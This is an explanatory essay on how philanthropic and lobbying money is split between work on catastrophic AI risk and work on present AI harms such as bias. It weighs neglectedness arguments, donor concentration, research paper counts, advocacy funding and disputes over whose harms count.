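*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* has a model that partly answers this. Suppose a solution will cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, and the cost is as likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If the world will spend $5 billion anyway, another $5 billion has about a 15% chance of making the difference:

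log(10 ÷ 5) ÷ log(100 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.15

Doubling the total again, to $20 billion, adds another 15 percentage points. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the result is all or nothing. Each doubling adds less when the cost is more uncertain, only 7.5 points if it could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion. Neglectedness still matters for an all-or-nothing problem as long as nobody knows how hard the problem is, which is certainly true of alignment.

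Another criticism is that low funding may have a good explanation. sbehmer (2018), in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, imagines donors who all share the same values and know the facts. They would move money to whichever cause did the most good per dollar until the funded causes were equal on that measure. A cause with a small budget would then be no better than one with a large budget, and a cause with no budget would be worse than either. sbehmer adds that even when two causes seem equally important and tractable, other donors may have noticed something that makes one less promising than it seems.

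Commenters also disagreed with sbehmer about whether returns to research diminish. One cited evidence that scientific progress takes more and more researchers. sbehmer answered that this evidence measures progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. Whether returns have diminished depends on whether the benefit comes from the percentage increase or from the number of transistors added.

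Actual donors differ from one another more than sbehmer assumed, especially across the two AI agendas. Coefficient Giving compares many catastrophic-risk projects with one another, so a small budget for one of them may only mean that the staff judged that project weak. The foundations in Humanity AI have other aims and mostly choose among other projects, so nothing pushes the two agendas towards equal returns.

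The difference between a donor's values and society's can be a better guide to neglect than the budget. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano argued that a donor who cares about an outcome ten times as much as society does should expect about ten times the usual return from working on it. Society stops spending on a cause when the next dollar seems no better spent there than elsewhere, and the donor values what that dollar buys ten times as highly. But Christiano added that the relevant comparison is with the donor who cares least about the cause and still gives to it. Someone who cares about AI catastrophe far more than the average taxpayer, but no more than the people already funding the work, should not expect a higher return than usual. The same applies to a new donor who cares about biased software as much as the foundations that already fund audits.

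## Why do people who see the same figures disagree?

A safety funder, a critic of the safety field and a consumer group could all accept that philanthropists committed $420–550 million to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and still disagree about what is neglected. The funder compares that money with the damage an AI disaster could do. The critic asks whose injuries count as a safety problem. The consumer group compares the resources behind work on present harms and on catastrophic risk with those of the companies that advocates of both want to regulate.

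### A small field with few donors

Coefficient Giving argues from the danger. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's own "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and estimated that climate philanthropy had about 20 times as much money as the field. That ratio has since shrunk. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now roughly 5 to 14 times what philanthropists committed to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2026. Someone who thought the field had far too little money at 20 to 1 could reasonably think the same at 5 to 1, because the comparison doesn't show how large either field should be.

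The appeal also rests on who gives the money. Coefficient Giving wrote that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as what the next dollar from its main funder, Good Ventures, would support. In policy work, a donor's identity affects what a group can achieve. For example, a right-of-centre group gains from having right-of-centre donors, and a European group from having European ones. A field could therefore have plenty of money and still be short of suitable donors. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made the two-to-five estimate, and its appeal included no calculation for it.

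Coefficient Giving admitted that the field's reliance on one funder had already done some harm. It had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that a smaller fund had acted earlier.

Campos and Schiff treat the same dependence on a few wealthy donors as a weakness of the movement, because it exposes the field to those donors' risks, as happened with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. They also worry about how close safety funders are to AI companies, and compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. Such ties may make funders reluctant to support work that company leaders would find hostile.

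The field's dependence on a few rich donors supports two opposite conclusions. Coefficient Giving infers that new donors should join, while a critic can infer that a handful of rich people have given the agenda more prominence than the public would have. New donors would answer the critic only if they came from outside that group. Forecasters expect much of the next money to come from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which would make the field less dependent on one couple but more dependent on the AI industry.

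### Harms that "safety" leaves out

Silva and Oduro argue that people who work on catastrophic risk now decide what "safety" means, and that this determines which harms companies and governments have to act on. Their complaint would still apply even if the two agendas had equal budgets.

Silva and Oduro's best example is the frameworks in which AI developers say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. They point out that these documents converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't call for any action if a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, hiring or criminal justice. The two exceptions are Nvidia's, under which an independent ethics committee reviews large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

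They found a similar boundary in research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in their count mention race in the abstract, and none names Black communities. Some papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but described the harm as an ethics problem.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Silva and Oduro's rules classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would usually have been excluded from the safety group before anyone checked that group for mentions of race. Their comparison of vocabulary is more convincing because they recorded vocabulary separately from the ethics or safety label. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the racial harm in safety terms.

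The foundations that fund work on present harms have been less combative. In the 2023 coalition's joint announcement on Omidyar Network's website, the ten members said that AI was already causing harm, often disproportionately to marginalized communities, but they also listed threats to national and international security. Michele Lawrence Jawando, a senior vice president at Omidyar Network, added a statement about steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". None of them claimed that safety funders had taken their money.

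### Two small fields beside a large industry

Some campaigners think the split between the two agendas matters much less than the weakness of both. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) list human extinction, chatbots implicated in suicides, biased decisions and lost jobs together as reasons to regulate AI. They blame corporate lobbying for Congress's failure to do so.

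Tanglis and O'Grady searched US lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles and data centres. In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 pairings (82%). Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 1,094.

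If corporate resistance is the main obstacle, moving $10 million from one agenda to the other would change little, while a law requiring independent audits of AI systems could help both. But a donor can decide how to divide $10 million and can't redirect a software company's lobbying budget. That sum is almost four times what the European AI & Society Fund distributed in 2025, so its division would matter to the groups that depend on such grants.

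Companies also don't oppose the two agendas equally. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that lobbies for safety laws. People who distrust these ties between AI companies and work on catastrophic risk don't accept that both agendas face the same opponent.

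### Has one agenda grown at the other's expense?

A gap between the two fields is not enough to support the distraction argument. If safety had displaced ethics, one would expect foundations to have cut bias grants as they began funding safety, researchers to have switched from ethics to safety, and conferences to have accepted fewer ethics papers.

There is little sign that the two fields compete for the same donors' money. None of the six largest funders of catastrophic-risk work belongs to Humanity AI. When Good Ventures spends more on AI safety, it probably takes the money from its other causes, such as global health, and not from a Ford Foundation grant on civil rights. The Packard Foundation is a partial exception, since it belongs to both coalitions and has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It could have spent that money on present harms, but the sum is tiny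 compared with either field's budget.

Alarm about advanced AI may even have helped raise money for present-harm work. The 2023 coalition of foundations used the British summit on AI safety to announce its joint commitment, though the foundations might have made many of those grants anyway.

Conference papers give the distraction argument more support, though less than it first seems. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted 13,214 more papers in 2025 than in 2020. Ethics papers made up 6.8% of the increase, more than their 4.6% share of papers in 2020, and safety papers made up 9.4%.

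Ethics papers made up 4.2% of papers at the seven general conferences in 2025. If nearly all of the 138 papers at the specialist ethics conferences in 2020 were ethics papers, the general conferences published only about 180–200 of that year's 318 ethics papers, or roughly 3% of their output. The share at the general conferences must therefore have risen after 2020 and peaked before falling to its 2025 level. The fall coincided with the surge in safety papers, but many other subjects could also have lost share as research on language models boomed.

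Movement of researchers between the two fields is the hardest to check. Roytburg and Miller counted people who used both fields' terms, but their totals don't show who switched. Someone with dated author lists could follow everyone who published an ethics paper in 2020–2022 and see what they were writing in 2025. That would still miss a student who would have studied fairness but chose safety because Coefficient Giving was offering scholarships.

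Present-harm work has had its most visible losses in government, mostly for political reasons. The Trump administration would probably have cancelled the US National Science Foundation's grants on bias and misinformation even if nobody had worried about AI takeover. NIST dropped "AI safety" from its research agreement along with "AI fairness".

The British institute is a better example of displacement because it gave up one agenda to concentrate on the other within a single budget, though how much money it moved is unknown.

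These figures can't rule out that the number of ethics papers would have grown even faster without competition from work on catastrophic risk. They also don't measure policymakers' attention. A minister who spends an afternoon hearing about engineered pandemics can't spend it on welfare software, and nobody has counted how often that happens.

### Is advocacy shorter of money than research?

Some people concerned about catastrophic risk now think that research has enough money but political work doesn't. A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, compares the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by "the biggest AI safety c4".

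The name comes from US tax law. A 501(c)(3) charity can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in election campaigns, but its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit as long as social welfare remains its main purpose, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

The difference affects how much a donor can give at the same personal cost. In the post's example, someone with an income of $5 million plans to give a charity $1 million:

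1. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, earns no deduction.
2. The other $975,000 reduces the donor's tax by 35%, or $341,250.
3. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group would cost the donor the same as giving a larger amount to the charity. The donor would prefer the advocacy group only if each dollar it received did about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar to the charity.

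The post argues that the difference is much larger than that because so little of the existing money goes to advocacy. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, nearly $40 million to the training programme MATS and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, all of which are charities. Most private foundations also avoid 501(c)(4) groups because the rules are burdensome, and Coefficient Giving is cautious about political controversy.

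The post's evidence on policy grants is poor. Its author searched 158 Coefficient Giving grants for the word "policy" and found three. A commenter quickly named five more recipients of over $1 million each. The author conceded the point but said all five seemed to be charities. Another commenter objected that charities such as PauseAI also do advocacy, and that most of them are short of money too. On that view, advocacy is short of money whatever a group's tax status.

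Both numbers in the headline comparison also need correcting. The industry figure is based on the $105 million that 11 big technology companies spent on all federal lobbying, including on subjects such as tax. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* (2025) gives a closer measure, reporting that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025. That total excludes spending on companies' own staff lobbyists but includes fees from clients in other industries. So $100 million is a plausible figure for everyone's AI-related lobbying, but too high for AI companies' lobbying on AI.

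The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent the $310,000 on lobbying, but it was probably not the biggest spender. In a filing to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for one quarter of 2024, or $920,000 a year at that rate. The post mentions this group, which is also a 501(c)(4) and received $3 million from Coefficient Giving that August. The Action Fund's total may also be higher. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend* (2026) adds $110,000 for an outside firm, although the site's automated check could not verify the figure.

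Election money has changed the picture more. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and oversight, has ties to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. When the post appeared, the group's known funding was $20 million from Anthropic, less than a sixth of the $125 million behind Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing strict AI regulation. By the end of June, its organizers said they had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

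| Comparison | Industry side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's headline | $100 million or more, 11 companies, all subjects, 2025 | $310,000, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 2025 | Over 320 to 1 |
| One company and one group | $3.0 million, OpenAI, 2025 | $920,000, Americans for Responsible Innovation, at its late-2024 rate | 3 to 1 |
| Election and advocacy funds | $125 million, Leading the Future | $80 million, Public First Action, by June 2026 | 1.6 to 1 |
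| Lobbyist–client pairings on AI, 2025 | 5,016, companies and trade groups | 1,094, all other clients | 4.6 to 1 |

The industry has more in every row, but its opponents look barely present only in the first. The third row leaves out $65 million that Meta planned to spend on its own super PACs. Including it would raise the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. The row also compares money raised rather than spent. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $20 million to two allied committees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

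The two sides are also hard to separate. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied a quarter of Public First Action's money, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes how little such groups disclose about the rest of their funding. On the industry side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the main donors to Leading the Future. They give in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

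To show that lobbying works, the post cites the 2024 veto of a California AI safety bill after heavy industry lobbying, and the weakening of US export controls after Nvidia increased its lobbying sevenfold. Both fit the argument, but the governor and the administration may have had other reasons. The case for advocacy is still stronger than the headline numbers. Coefficient Giving's own account of why policy groups need varied donors supports it, and the $80 million suggests that willing donors exist, though it also makes the shortage smaller than it was when the post appeared.

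### Is there a matching gap for present harms?

Nobody has published what present-harm groups spend on lobbying about AI. The nearest figure is the 18% of lobbyist–client pairings in which the client isn't a company, but it combines groups working on present harms, groups working on catastrophic risk, and universities, some of which were presumably asking for research money. Unions and civil rights organizations have lobbied in Washington for decades, but AI is one of many subjects they lobby on.

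The available grants don't suggest that present-harm advocacy is less well funded than research in the same field. Much of the money in the MacArthur Foundation's batch of aligned grants goes to policy advice and public debate. Humanity AI's $500,000 grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology is more than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

However, the legal obstacle may be greater for present-harm campaigners, because their main donors, Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, are private foundations, and the rules that discourage gifts to 501(c)(4) groups apply directly to them. These campaigners also have no gift of their own comparable to Anthropic's $20 million. They may benefit from some of that money, though, because Public First Action works on child safety and worker protections as well as the risks of advanced AI.

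### Facts, odds and whose harm counts

Better records would settle some of these disputes. Dated author lists would show whether researchers switched fields, and foundations could publish what they give to political work. Other factual questions are harder because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Campos and Schiff discuss one example, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company speed up AI development, while defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and the grant bought some influence over safety. If the critics are right, a table that lists the grant as safety funding includes money that increased the risk.

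People would still disagree about the size of the risk even with perfect records. Suppose one donor puts the chance that AI kills everybody at 1% and another at 0.001%. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million for the first donor and 80,000 for the second. That thousandfold difference is far larger than any gap between the two agendas' budgets. Neither donor can wait for experience to correct their estimate, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

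"Short-term" and "long-term" are also crude names for the two sides. Campos and Schiff describe a proposal by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone to ask four separate questions: whether someone focuses on AI's current or possible future abilities, on present or future effects, on well-established or uncertain problems, and on extreme risks or risks of every size. A researcher who tests today's chatbots because they might reveal how a future system could deceive people would be on the "present" side of the first question and the "future" side of the second.

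People who agree on the odds can also disagree about whose harm counts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that superhuman AI was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva and Oduro object to his use of "humanity". They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he stood for everyone. In their view, this is why severe and lasting harm to Black people is classed as bias, while a threat that would also reach powerful people is called a catastrophe.

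Someone on the catastrophic-risk side could answer that extinction would kill Black people too, and that the stakes are even larger if future generations count. Silva and Oduro doubt whether a field that rarely studies people will protect the ones it doesn't study. Anyone who shares that doubt could accept a high probability of disaster and still want the next dollar spent on auditing hospital software.

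Some of the resentment has little to do with money or probability. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, some ethics researchers asked why he had not protested when the company pushed out Timnit Gebru a little over two years earlier. Groups from both agendas still signed the April 2026 letter asking Congress for more money for NIST and its AI centre.
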